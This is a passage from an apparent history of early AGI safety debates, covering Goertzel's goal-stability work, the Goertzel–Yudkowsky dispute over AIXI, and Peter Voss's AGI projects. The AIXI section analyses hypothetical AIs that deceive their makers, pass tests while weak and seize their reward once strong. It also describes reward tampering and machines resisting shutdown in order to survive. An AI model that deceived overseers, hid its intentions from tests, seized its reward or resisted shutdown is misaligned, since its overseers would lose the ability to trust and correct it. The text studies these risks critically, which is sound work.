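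The ninth recommendation was to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later. Goertzel and Pitt feared that better technology would eventually let people with little interest in ethics rush ahead by brute force. They also expected government bans to fail, because AGI would be too valuable to give up and secret work on it would be hard to detect. They advised starting early but letting the machine improve itself slowly. However, a developer who believes careless rivals are close behind has a strong reason to start early and ignore the advice about improving slowly.

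That January, Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, asked Goertzel about his methods of reasoning. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, they agreed that AGI would likely be built that century, that it might threaten humanity's existence, and that a good result would take careful effort. Goertzel usually defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, whatever the goals were. But he felt that turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse was a "stupid" goal, somehow out of harmony with the cosmos.

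Goal drift would be less dangerous if intelligence itself steered minds away from absurd or cruel goals. Muehlhauser replied that the Mickey Mouse goal was stupid only by the standards of someone with other goals. Goertzel admitted he was reporting an intuition. A commenter on *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* thought neither side knew anything useful about which goals were compatible with great power, and so saw no reason to expect power to favour human values.

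### Stable goals, but only for a superintelligence

Goertzel returned to the mathematics more than two decades after putting it off. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he looked for higher-level goals that would either keep an AGI's other goals stable or control how they changed. He later said he had used fixed-point theorems, which give conditions under which a mapping leaves some value unchanged. In the earlier repair example, an error of 1 percentage point is a fixed point because the next rewrite leaves it at 1.

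Goertzel described the results in 2026, in a two-hour debate with Liron Shapira titled *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. He said he had convinced himself that a compassionate superintelligence with the right design would probably stay compassionate, because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He had not been able to show the same for an AGI of roughly human intelligence, which could not model itself and the world well enough. He had also tried and failed to show that an AGI with bad values would become good as it grew more intelligent. He thought the main obstacle was the lack of a formal model of the human world. In 2012, he and Pitt had already listed the difficulty of formalising the environment among their objections to proofs.

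So Goertzel had become more confident about AIs far more intelligent than people, but the first AGI was still a problem. This mattered because he considered the period between human-level AGI and superintelligence the most dangerous. He worried mainly that rival leaders would use early AGIs against each other. Shapira pointed out that an AI might also settle on terrible values during that period and then keep them. If Goertzel's stability result applied to bad goals as well as good ones, it would imply that such values would last.

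Goertzel also came to expect a faster rise to superhuman intelligence. At Webmind he had thought it would take a few years, but in 2026 he expected human-level AGI around 2029 and a massive increase in ability 6 to 12 months later. That would leave people much less time to study early systems. He hoped the AGI would be cautious about altering itself, as a person would be about using a soldering iron on his own brain.

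Goertzel had published an essay, *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, in answer to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. Shapira read out a passage from one of Goertzel's posts, which accused Yudkowsky of treating intelligence as pure optimisation, separate from the bodily and social experience that shapes real minds. In the debate Goertzel called it "dishonest and misleading" to stress that any level of intelligence could in principle go with any goal. He conceded that this was probably true, but said developers would not be choosing minds at random. He compared the developers' task to raising children and said his three adult children had turned out well. Shapira answered that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion is built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion is built in, and said developers would have to build it into an AGI.

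Goertzel still blamed the lack of AGI on a lack of effort, much as he had blamed Webmind's failure on a lack of money. When Shapira reminded him of a 2007 talk that promised AGI in ten years, he replied that the title had included the words "If We Really, Really Try", and that humanity had not tried. But he himself had been trying to build AGI since the 1990s. In 2026 his team had just spent three years building a new framework, Hyperon, and was moving two decades of prototypes into it. When Shapira asked whether he would double the speed of everyone's AI research, he said yes, because he expected his own group to finish first.

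Goertzel finally has a self-modifying system to study in OmegaCLAW, a current project that combines a language model with a symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code during a conversation. It sometimes misunderstands what its user wants, and it has occasionally changed its code so badly that it stopped working. The team now makes it test changes on a clone first. In January 2001, Goertzel had cited such tests as a reason to expect goals to drift. Testing on a clone protects OmegaCLAW from breaking itself, but it can detect drift only if someone checks the clone's goals as well as its code.

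OmegaCLAW did not yet have much of a goal system to check. Goertzel expected to add one, with compassion among its top goals, by the end of the summer, and to start experimenting with it in the autumn. Shapira asked when Goertzel would start giving up some capability for better alignment. Goertzel replied that his projects had not reached that point.

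## The dispute over AIXI: could a dangerous design look successful?

In early 2003, Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued on the AGI list about whether programmers could learn to make an AI moral by raising a young one, as Goertzel planned to do with Novamente. Yudkowsky thought such an AI could pass every test and still wipe out humanity once it became clever enough. He used Hutter's AIXI, a design that existed only as mathematics, to make his case.

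Goertzel was already explaining AIXI to the list in early November 2002. By 20 May 2003, Yudkowsky had referred readers of the Extropians list to part of the discussion in *Status of Superrationality* (2003), and later readers also dated the discussion to 2003. It therefore took place within about six months of the change of mind that Yudkowsky placed in late 2002. He told Goertzel he had originally expected his theory to show that AI was hard to get badly wrong, in which case he could have relaxed or worked on ordinary AI development.

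### What AIXI computes

AIXI deals with an unknown world in steps. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a number called a reward. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a chapter for Goertzel's book on AGI, defined the action it should take. In slightly simplified notation, the choice at step *k* is

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × W

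W = Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards, *m* is the last step AIXI plans for, and the braces show what each operation ranges over. Each *q* is a program that might be running the world, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. U is a universal computer, which can run any program. The second line adds up the weights of all the programs that would output exactly these observations and rewards given these actions.

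AIXI gives shorter programs more weight, which amounts to assuming that the world is probably simple. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. AIXI drops any program that its experience contradicts and uses the rest to predict what would follow each action. The sums average over what it might observe, and each "max" assumes that it will choose the best action at that later step. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. The formula contains nothing about people or any goal except reward.

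No computer could carry this out, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method for telling whether a given one will ever produce an answer. Hutter therefore defined AIXI-tl, which a computer could run in principle. It considers only decision-making programs that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps to choose an action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will receive. AIXI-tl keeps only the programs it can prove never overestimate their reward, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

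Each decision takes about *t* × 2ˡ steps. Setting *l* to 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of text, multiplies *t* by a number with more than 300 digits. In a message reproduced in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, Goertzel called the work "more exciting theoretically than pragmatically" for this reason. Another member of the mailing list disagreed and estimated that the approach could be practical for human-level AGI on silicon chips.

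### An example with no unstated features

Nobody could build AIXI, but Yudkowsky valued it because its definition was complete. When he criticised an informal design, its author could always mention another feature that would solve the problem. He complained that Hibbard had answered one of his criticisms by saying that Yudkowsky had forgotten about an algorithm for temporal credit assignment, which works out which earlier actions earned a later reward. Nobody could add features to AIXI mid-argument, so Yudkowsky called it an "acid test" of a person's intuitions.

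Yudkowsky then challenged Goertzel to accept a "practice loss" if Yudkowsky could show that Goertzel's own strategy, applied to AIXI, would wipe out humanity, and that Goertzel had not noticed. Goertzel would not have to stop work on Novamente, only admit that he was not yet ready to create an AI more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky said he had one practice loss himself and had changed his behaviour because of it.

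The challenge rested on the assumption that someone who could not see a danger in AIXI could not build safety into Novamente. Yudkowsky argued that a designer who understands a behaviour well enough to code it can tell from AIXI's definition whether AIXI would show that behaviour. He claimed to have spotted three fundamental differences as soon as he read the definition.

This is a reasonable test of understanding, but losing the argument about AIXI would not by itself show that Novamente would fail. AIXI pursues only reward and can search without limit. Novamente would run on ordinary computers, and Goertzel meant to program some of its values directly. To show that it would fail in the same way, Yudkowsky needed to identify a weakness the two designs shared. The obvious candidate was Goertzel's plan to teach the Hard values, life and happiness, through pleasure.

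### Silent catastrophic failure

Yudkowsky called the danger "silent catastrophic failure". The AI seems to learn morality well, its builders seem to be making discoveries, and everything goes roughly as they expected. Then the AI becomes superintelligent and does something that kills everyone as a side effect.

His example was a programmer who mistakenly believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AI can improve itself no faster than linearly. He therefore builds a completely selfish AI and teaches it that cooperation is in its interest. While the AI is young, he controls most of what it knows and can punish it for misbehaving, so cooperation really is in its interest, and it cooperates as his theory predicted.

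Later it discovers that he was wrong, because a superintelligence would gain more by turning people into computing material than by trading with them, and its intelligence is growing much faster than he thinks. It also knows how to deceive him, because he had to explain deception to teach it why cooperation needs safeguards. It invents an attractive theory about the enormous wealth that people and AIs will create together, and presents this as its current thinking. Then it offers to design a much better antibiotic if he will let it experiment with making proteins. A year later it has converted the solar system into computers. Yudkowsky thought this would take far less time, but he allowed a year because Goertzel expected slower self-improvement.

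In this story, the AI cooperates in the early tests because it correctly believes that cooperation is in its interest. It has no secret plan at this stage, so if the programmer read its every thought, he would find only a selfish mind with good reasons to behave well, which is what he had set out to build.

A simple calculation shows why the behaviour might change without warning. Suppose an AI can receive between 0 and 1 unit of reward at each step, and earns 0.8 on average by behaving well. It could also try to seize control of the reward, which would give it 1 unit at every later step if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. If its chance of success is *p*, the attempt is worth *p* units a step on average. An AI that only maximises expected reward will therefore behave well while *p* is below 0.8 and try to seize control when *p* rises above it. Tests at *p* = 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 would all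 give the same excellent results, and the programmers could not use them to distinguish this AI from a benevolent one, which would also pass.

The calculation assumes that the AI judges its own chances correctly. An AI that judged them badly might think it had a 90 per cent chance of success when it really had 10 per cent, try too early, and fail where its makers could see it. Silent failure would therefore be less likely in a system as error-prone as Novamente than the AIXI example suggests. The programmers could also look for the flaw by placing the young AI in a simulated world where cheating goes unpunished. But the programmer in Yudkowsky's example would have no reason to run that test, because he thinks selfishness is harmless.

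The motive in the calculation was a known worry about AIXI. Hutter announced his model on another mailing list in April 2002, and Wei Dai, a programmer who also took part in the AGI list's discussion, replied to him in *decision theory papers* (Dai 2002). Dai later recalled arguing to Hutter that year that AIXI would take control of its own reward, and getting no answer.

Hutter acknowledged elsewhere that intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the people who reward them, but he considered this a general problem with successful AI. He thought AIXI would probably not tamper with its own reward signal because doing so would harm its long-term survival, which is much the same reason most people avoid hard drugs. But tampering might not shorten its life, since an agent could secure its reward and also protect the equipment that supplies it. In 2011 Ring and Orseau analysed agents modelled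 closely on AIXI that could alter their own inputs and whose code the environment could change. They found that under reasonable conditions the reward-seeking agent acted as if its only task was to survive.

### Goertzel's answer

Goertzel agreed that such a failure "could happen" and that AI morality was a deep and difficult problem, and he credited Yudkowsky with demonstrating this. But he had read nothing by Yudkowsky that supported even a rough, intuitive estimate of how likely the disaster was. Yudkowsky's published work also had not convinced him that AI had no significant chance of turning out well by accident.

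According to Yudkowsky's summary of Goertzel's position, programmers should concentrate on making AI work at all, because an informal theory of morality would be enough to start with and they would learn the rest by raising the AI. Goertzel called this almost a good summary but said it made him sound too certain. He was not sure an informal theory would be enough, and he thought AGI research might eventually show that a systematic theory was necessary. But he did not think anyone yet knew enough about AGI to tell whether such a theory was necessary, or even possible.

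As in the argument over goal drift, Goertzel expected to learn more from experiments. He thought mathematical theory would become really useful only when it developed together with practical work, and he contrasted himself with Legg, who was more hopeful about mathematics.

He also had very little time. He was typing at about 90 words a minute between other jobs, and had to leave in half an hour for a meeting about possible funding for Novamente, then finish a paper on using Novamente to work out how genes regulate each other. He spent about 30 per cent of his time purely on AGI and hoped to raise this to 80 per cent in a couple of years. He said what he noticed about AIXI in a few spare moments showed little about what his team would notice in Novamente, which they understood far better.

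Yudkowsky replied that lack of time did not make ignorance less dangerous. He suggested that "I was feeling really tired that day" was one of the most likely epitaphs for the human species. He had only asked Goertzel to admit that he was not ready yet, and he thought Goertzel's being too busy to consider the problem supported that conclusion.

Both had a point. A few hurried emails are poor evidence of how well a team understands its own design. But Goertzel was postponing the safety question to do work meant to bring the machine closer. He expected to have more time for theory after Novamente had advanced, so he would have the least time to think about safety while making the decisions that were hardest to reverse. In this case, fear of running out of money directly affected his answer to a safety argument, because it led him to spend the hours he needed to consider it on other work.

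### Could experiments show whether a theory was needed?

Yudkowsky thought Goertzel's plan was circular. Goertzel would use experiments to decide whether he needed a systematic theory of AI morality, but Yudkowsky argued that without the theory, Goertzel could not judge how dangerous it was to lack one. He would not know which errors stay hidden during experiments, so good results would not show that the theory was unnecessary.

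The objection is strong, but it holds only when an experiment reveals a problem. If a young AI lied to its teachers whenever they left the room, Goertzel would have learned that his methods were inadequate and that he needed a theory. A clean record would be much harder to interpret, especially if the AI had become capable enough to recognise a test. Goertzel therefore needed to say in advance what result would make him stop and work on theory, but he did not do so in these replies.

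His own objection to Yudkowsky was also serious. A theory that nobody has tried on a real system may precisely describe a kind of machine that nobody will build. People built steam engines long before scientists developed thermodynamics to explain them.

Engineers could study a boiler that had exploded and build a better one, but Yudkowsky worried that the first serious AGI accident might leave nobody to study it. Theory and experiment could still have been combined on systems too weak to cause such an accident. Researchers would use a theory to predict which faults ordinary tests miss, then deliberately put those faults into small systems and see whether they could detect them. Goertzel was prepared to experiment and Yudkowsky had a list of predicted faults, so each had part of what this needed.

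### How much weight could unpublished theory carry?

When Goertzel asked for a probability, Yudkowsky replied that nobody could formally prove how often the failure would occur, because that depended on human mistakes. He said every mistake about AI morality he had seen so far would lead to the failure if someone followed the mistake through. He had chosen and interpreted these cases himself, so they were weak evidence about the next design.

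His stronger claim came from what he called a "vast body of unpublished theory". He said that a moral AI must contain a "critical string", information too long to arise by chance. Its makers would have to transfer this information from existing people or repeat human evolution in impossible detail. He argued that they could not settle for a mediocre result either, because building even an AI that merely failed to kill everyone would take nearly as much theoretical skill.

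If the information were only 100 bits long, random guessing would produce it about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so the argument about chance is easy to accept. It does not rule out Goertzel's method, however, because he proposed to teach the AI. A teacher who rewards an AI for kindness is transferring information from a person to a machine, which is one of the two routes that Yudkowsky allowed. Ruling out the method would require showing that teaching transfers the wrong information.

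Yudkowsky knew that he was asking for trust. He compared himself to an expert whose conclusions rest on so many earlier ones that an outsider cannot follow them in the time available. He told Goertzel to check the conclusions such an expert could explain and use the results to judge how far to trust the rest, rather than treat the expert as a witch doctor or a fraud. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not do this reliably himself with experts on international politics.

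This advice is sensible for judging whether someone is competent, but it gives much weaker support for a specific probability of disaster. The expert chooses which conclusions to explain, and will naturally choose good ones. He may also be right about one subject and wrong about a related one. The fair response to Yudkowsky's claim was to take the possibility seriously, look hard for the fault he described, and ask him to publish the argument.

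Yudkowsky's argument should also have carried less weight over time if he never published it. Seven years later, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel said he still had not found a clear argument, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics. By then Yudkowsky had published a good deal about why human values are hard to specify, so Goertzel's complaint was partly that he was unconvinced. But he had also waited a long time for a connected argument that a critic could check step by step.

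### The game AIXI-tl could not win

Yudkowsky offered a conclusion about AIXI-tl for others to check. He said he could describe a fair, physically possible task at which a person would earn more reward than AIXI-tl, because the person could reason in a way it could not. Goertzel answered that he did not see this and did not believe it.

Legg guessed that the task might involve Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent system of mathematics above a certain strength contains true statements it cannot prove. An examiner could reward AIXI-tl for saying which statements were true. Yudkowsky replied that this would not work, because people cannot prove those statements within the system either. They rely on never having found a contradiction in mathematics, and AIXI-tl could learn from the same experience. He expected it to do far better than people in a fair contest of this kind.

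His actual example was a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of oneself. In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets, say, 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, so standard game theory recommends it.

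A player who knows that the other player is an exact duplicate can reason differently. Both will think the same way and reach the same decision, so the only possible results are 3 points each or 1 point each, and cooperating is better. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. Yudkowsky generalised it into what he called the Golden Law, under which an agent should choose as if it were deciding for every sufficiently similar decision process, wherever that process is running.

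AIXI treats its own actions as inputs to a world outside itself, and nothing in its definition identifies another part of that world as a copy making the same calculation. AIXI-tl cannot simulate its copy either, because running the copy takes about *t* × 2ˡ steps, while each of the programs AIXI-tl chooses between can run for only *t* steps.

Dai questioned whether superrationality helped the case, because game theorists did not generally accept it. Yudkowsky replied that Dai had already stated the principle behind it in his own definition of expected utility. In May 2003 Yudkowsky admitted that he disagreed with the consensus about what was rational. He argued that his method earned more and that game theorists had often been slow to recognise such cases. Judged by reward, he was right that two cooperating copies do better than two defecting ones.

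The example does not contradict Hutter's mathematics. Hutter compared agents facing the same environment, but here the person and AIXI-tl face different opponents, because each plays against a copy of itself. The result might also change if the game lasted many rounds. Two identical agents with identical experiences always make the same move, so a short program that predicts "the other player does what I do" would fit everything that happened. An agent that came to rely on this program would cooperate. But if both agents began by defecting and never tried cooperating, they might never find this out, because AIXI learns from the results of the actions it takes and may stay wrong about the ones it avoids.

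Even if Yudkowsky had completely won this point, Goertzel would have learned little about safety from it. Yudkowsky had deliberately chosen a task that was scored by reward and unrelated to Friendliness. He had found a limit on AIXI-tl's ability, and he wanted this to count as evidence that he understood a different problem, how a capable machine might kill people. Finding the limit showed that he could quickly spot a flaw in a famous design, but not how likely an AI was to harm the people who taught it.

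### Later theories of agents and their copies

Dai developed the idea further in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). His proposed AI considers each answer its program could give, works out what would follow everywhere the program has an effect, and chooses on that basis. In one example, a very accurate predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks the AI for $100, and on tails it pays out only if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. Dai's AI pays, because the same answer determines what the predictor computes on tails. The theory relies on a "mathematical intuition module" to judge how one computation bears on another, but Dai did not specify how to build it. His proposal could therefore still contain the kind of unstated feature that Yudkowsky had wanted to exclude.

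Other researchers returned to AIXI's trouble with representing itself. Nate Soares's *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* (2014) described a game that AIXI-tl loses because winning requires it to commit itself by changing its own code. Some commenters disputed his claim that AIXI-tl's way of learning could not discover the relevant facts. He settled for the more modest conclusion that AIXI did not capture everything he wanted from a theory, and that building AGI would take more than approximating AIXI better.

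In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger set out Yudkowsky's later case against the model. One objection is that a robot running AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer because it does not understand that the computer is itself. A commenter who had discussed this with Hutter reported that Hutter did not expect the problem to matter in practice, because the robot would build a model of its body by seeing its own hand holding a pen and reading what it had written. If Hutter was wrong, AIXI is a poor example of a design that looks successful until it is too late, because its makers would have plenty of warning when the robot wrecked its own hardware.

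In 2023 *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by a Google DeepMind team that included Catt, Grau Moya and Hutter, defined Self-AIXI, an agent that does predict itself. AIXI plans by searching through its possible future actions, whereas Self-AIXI learns to predict what it will do and improves on that prediction one action at a time. The team proved that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's. Predicting itself is a step towards recognising a copy, but Self-AIXI still seeks reward, so it still has a motive to take control of the reward. Superrationality would not remove that motive either. Yudkowsky told Dai in 2003 that an agent could follow the Golden Law without being altruistic, since its goals might concern only itself.

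## Peter Voss and Adaptive AI: general intelligence as a danger and a safeguard

Goertzel conceded that an AI like his might turn out badly. Peter Voss, who was building an AGI in Los Angeles in the same years, thought the machine was unlikely to cause harm on its own. He worried more about what people would do with it, and hoped it would protect them from other disasters.

Danaylov (2014), in *Peter Voss [Part 2]*, recounts that Voss founded a software company in South Africa, listed it on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange with several hundred employees, and sold his interest in 1993. He then studied psychology, the theory of knowledge and computer science.

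On 10 December 2001, Voss announced a company that would develop and sell a general intelligence engine. In *Adaptive Intelligence Inc*, Voss (2001) thought the engine would probably be the first of its kind, and asked for staff, partners, investors and advice. Programmers needed no experience of AI, because the project covered "totally new territory". Daniel Ust, a software tester, replied within two hours to ask for a junior job. The appeal also went to SL4, whose members were debating Friendly AI, but it did not mention safety.

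Two weeks later Voss advertised one-day sessions in San Diego, Los Angeles and the Bay Area, where he would present his theory and his business plans (*Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*). By December 2002, he needed one or two full-time people to design training and testing tasks and analyse the results. He was ready to start teaching his system, which Webmind never managed to do with its much larger staff.

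### An animal-level mind on one computer

Voss could begin teaching early because his first goal was simpler. In *Essentials of General Intelligence*, he proposed to start with the learning ability of an animal and leave language, logic and abstract thought for later. He also considered robotics an unnecessary expense. Helen Keller was deaf and blind and Stephen Hawking was almost completely paralysed, so high intelligence evidently does not need a full set of senses or a working body.

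The prototype received information through virtual senses called probes and stored it as patterns in a single network. Each pattern was a list of numbers, one per feature, with a tolerance around each number. Suppose the system has stored a ball with a width of 10 and a brightness of 6, and a tolerance of 1 for each. If it then detects an object with a width of 10.4 and a brightness of 6.2, it treats the object as another example and merges it with the stored pattern, a process Voss called "nudging". An object with a width of 14 would need a new pattern. The system deleted patterns that turned out not to matter.

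The system linked patterns that occurred together, in sequence or near each other in space. When it recognised one pattern, activation spread along the links and made related patterns easier to recognise. The system learned actions from a teacher or by trying things at random, and feedback strengthened or weakened the connection between a situation and a response. Another probe let it monitor and adjust its own settings, such as how fast it learned.

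All this ran on one ordinary PC with 512 megabytes of memory, which could process several complex patterns a second against a store of more than a million features. Voss avoided the slowness that had stopped Goertzel from teaching Webmind, at least while the patterns were simple.

Voss also rejected de Garis's method of evolving circuits. Evolution needs a score to select by, and nobody had a function that measured general intelligence on a single scale. Evolved systems are also hard to understand, and Voss wanted engineers to be able to trace how his system reached a decision. That would help anyone looking for dangerous goals, but he listed it as an advantage for design and debugging.

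The greatest technical risk was Voss's belief that higher thought would need no basic functions beyond those of animals. He argued that the step from higher animals to humans was small in genetic and evolutionary terms, so language and logic must be elaborations of abilities that animals already have. But a small genetic change can have a large effect, and engineers might reproduce the animal abilities without knowing what that change was. If Voss was wrong, his prototype could pass all its early tests and never learn to reason.

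### What would have counted as progress

Voss admitted that nobody had an agreed measure of low-level general intelligence. He proposed three tests in simulated two-dimensional worlds:

- A security monitor would learn what a building normally looks like, then report minor or known disturbances as yellow and everything else as red. It would have to work out for itself when to look more closely.
- A sight assistant would move an artificial eye on spoken command and name at least a hundred objects, including new ones that a trainer introduced.
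- A maze explorer would find out which objects helped or hindered it and learn to reach hidden rewards.

Voss acknowledged that other programs had done such things many times. His would be different because one engine would learn all three tasks without task-specific programming or settings. By this standard, a system that needed new code for each task would have failed, however well it performed.

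This criterion is clearer than Goertzel's estimate that Webmind was three-quarters finished. But engineers who know the three tasks in advance could easily meet it by unintentionally fitting the engine to those tasks. Voss could have guarded against this by having an outsider choose a fourth task after the code was frozen. He also set no deadline and named no result that would make him abandon the design. Because all three tasks involved perception and simple action, success would have provided little evidence about whether the same functions could produce abstract thought.

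### Why hardly anyone was trying

In the 2002 chapter, Voss explained why he thought almost nobody was working properly on AGI, an estimate Goertzel had passed on in 2001. Arguments over books such as *The Bell Curve* had made general intelligence an unpopular subject in psychology. Some older researchers had tried to build it "in their youth" and given up. Universities and companies rewarded quick, specialised results. He also listed moral objections to AGI and fear of it among the reasons for the shortage of researchers.

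In a passage he wrote with Shane Legg, who then worked for him, Voss argued that the field had largely abandoned AGI rather than tried it and failed. This claim is hard to reconcile with his remark about researchers who had tried in their youth. It also makes the field's record look better than it was, since people often abandon a problem because their attempts have failed.

Voss did think the serious attempts had technical faults. A program like Cyc may attach no meaning to the facts about cats in its database because it has never seen a cat. He expected Novamente to have a milder form of the same problem, because its designers had written some of its high-level reasoning by hand. Even a project with a sound theory could go wrong if "commercial considerations hijack a project's direction" or if its engineers focused on performance too early.

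In 2002, Voss mostly foresaw failures of theory and concentration. He expected AGI to be hard, but "not nearly as difficult as most experts think". He did expect that scaling it up to human level would take very substantial resources.

### "Welcome or Fear?"

Voss (2006) discussed danger at length in a lecture in Florida on 10 December 2005, at a colloquium on the law of "transhuman persons". He told the audience to expect AGI in three to six years, which meant by the end of 2011. He thought it would pass human abilities within months once it could study by itself. He expected legislators to be too slow to control it, and he thought nobody could prevent it because too many people already had the essential knowledge.

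Voss then asked whether people should welcome AGI or fear it. He cited Bostrom's article on threats to human existence and named engineered diseases and runaway nanotechnology, which small groups might soon be able to unleash. He argued that an AGI could supply tools to prevent such disasters or protect people directly. It could also make people richer and happier, so fewer would hold grudges. He called AGI the "fastest and most direct way to protect and improve the human condition", which would make going without it dangerous too.

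The argument depends on the machine being fairly safe, and Voss thought it would be, mainly because it would want nothing for itself. Evolution gave people the desire for life and liberty, and engineers had little reason to add it to a machine. But a machine can have a reason to survive without an instinct to survive. A delivery robot cannot deliver anything after someone switches it off, so a sufficiently clever one would try to stay on. In a list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan answered one by one (Caplan 2016), Yudkowsky similarly argued that a machine that wants only paperclips could use people's atoms without hating them. The objection applied to Voss's design because he wanted the machine to pursue "self-generated" goals as well as those people gave it.

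Voss also believed that a rational machine would be moral. He had spent some time trying to base ethics on reason, and concluded that honesty and integrity were "just a by-product of rationality". This is plausible among people of similar strength. A shopkeeper who cheats will lose customers, which gives him a reason to be honest, but someone who will never need a customer again doesn't have that reason. The selfish AI in Yudkowsky's 2003 example cooperated out of the same self-interest until it was strong enough to stop. Caplan, who was sceptical of Yudkowsky's wider case, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". Voss may have meant more by rationality than the efficient pursuit of goals, but then he had to show that his engineers would build this broader rationality into the machine.

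Voss found an AGI that was purely a tool "much more frightening" than one with a mind of its own, because the tool would be only as moral as its owner, while an independent mind might be benign. He is right that an obedient machine would serve a murderer as readily as a doctor. But he also expected AGIs to have no agenda of their own. To refuse the murderer, a machine would have to care about something besides the murderer's instructions, and Voss did not say where that concern would come from if nobody designed it. It would also have to be the right concern, which was the problem Yudkowsky had been working on since 2001.

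Voss also hoped the machine would improve its owner by acting as a wise adviser. It would ask a man about to lose his temper whether he really wanted to. Voss thought people make better moral decisions when they see the consequences, because he believed everyone ultimately wants people to live happy lives. Good advice may well stop someone who would later regret a quarrel, but thinking through the consequences would also help a poisoner avoid mistakes. Voss partly recognised this problem when he wondered whether AGIs would be "moral amplifiers" that made good people better and bad people worse.

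Even if other dangers are serious, they do not settle how fast to build. Suppose they have a 0.5 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, and an AGI built now has a 20 per cent chance of doing so. Suppose also that ten years of safety research would halve the second figure, and that a working AGI would remove the other dangers. Then:

chance of survival if people build now = 0.80

chance of survival if they wait ten years = 0.995¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.86

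Waiting is better on these invented numbers, although AGI still protects people in the end. If the AGI built now had only a 2 per cent chance of disaster, waiting would be worse. Voss also saw a need to hurry because he thought a military might build an AGI for killing if a company like his did not build one first. But building one first would prevent this only if the company could also stop the military from building its own later, and he did not explain how it would do that.

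Voss never took up Yudkowsky's arguments by name in the lecture, although he had been a member of SL4, where Yudkowsky had published them years before. The only precaution he reported at his company was a core group of advisers who were "trying to think ahead" and guide the technology. He did not say who they were, what they had recommended, or whether they could halt the work. This was very little preparation for a machine that he expected within six years and that might outgrow human control within months after that. But it was consistent with his premises, since a machine without harmful motives mainly needs a responsible owner.

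### From the laboratory to the call centre

Voss launched Smart Action in 2008 to sell an automated telephone service that used his engine. In Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, he joked that people hate reaching a computer when they call a company, and that his would make them "hate it less".

Voss's experience with the business confirmed his 2002 warning. He told Emerj that programmers always get good results faster and more cheaply by coding human knowledge into a system, so a company with customers to satisfy gradually gives up generality. He therefore used the telephone business to fund a separate research company, AGI Innovations. He said it might take 18 months or three years for near-human AGI to have commercial uses.

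Voss ran Adaptive AI until 2017, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss*. His next company, Aigo.ai, sells what he calls a "chatbot with a brain". He said in an Intel podcast that it remembers each customer separately, so if someone buys chocolates for a niece's birthday, it can suggest them again the next year. Aigo.ai's customers include the 1-800-Flowers group. The Atlas Society credits the chatbot with replacing thousands of call-centre agents.

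That is a commercial success, and Voss avoided the bankruptcy that ended Webmind. But it is weak evidence for general intelligence, because taking orders and answering customers is a narrow job. The product also works only with text, although in 2002 Voss called language a "costly sideshow" at that stage. His research system has vision and learns in a virtual world, much as the prototype did more than twenty years earlier.

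FUTO's *Beyond LLMs* (2026), the announcement of a talk Voss gave that February, described Aigo as a "proto-AGI" that his company was upgrading to full human-level intelligence. He was still presenting AGI as a way to help humanity flourish.

### Design, money or the direction of the field?

Voss mostly blames the field for the delay in reaching AGI. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) complained that few people worked directly on AGI, that it attracted too little money, and that theoretical mistakes and a reliance on statistics were holding it back. *Concepts is All You Need* (2023), a white paper he co-wrote, called progress slower than "expected or necessary", chiefly because researchers had not asked what human-like thinking requires.

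This may explain why other people did not build Voss's kind of AGI, but it explains much less about his own project, which by his account had the right approach for over twenty years. He already knew in 2005 that the field was neglecting AGI, and he still forecast AGI in three to six years. Lack of money is a better excuse, since he had warned that scaling up would be expensive, but he made the forecast while running a small company that could barely pay new staff.

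In the Intel podcast, Voss came closest to admitting a problem with the design. He said one of his company's biggest worries had always been how to give an AGI the common sense it needed, because teaching it everything would take years of work by thousands of people. In 2002 he had expected the system to acquire most of its knowledge by itself, and had criticised the Cyc project for entering facts by hand. He now hoped to extract the knowledge from large language models, which he considered a dead end.

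Voss's main objection to those models is that they do not change after training, although they can keep new information in a temporary memory or an outside database. He said he would change his mind about the route to AGI if someone found a way to train a system in bulk and then update it in real time. He did not offer as clear a test for his own design.

Recent models have weakened the objection without meeting that test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reviewed GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that the head of NVIDIA had greeted with "AGI has arrived". On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments whose goals the player has to discover, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Voss had wanted a similar ability from his maze explorer. The difference between the scores suggests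 that a model with a good temporary memory can do much of what he thought required a model that changes as it learns, though he could still object that Astra will not retain what it learned.

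## Bill Hibbard: a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness?

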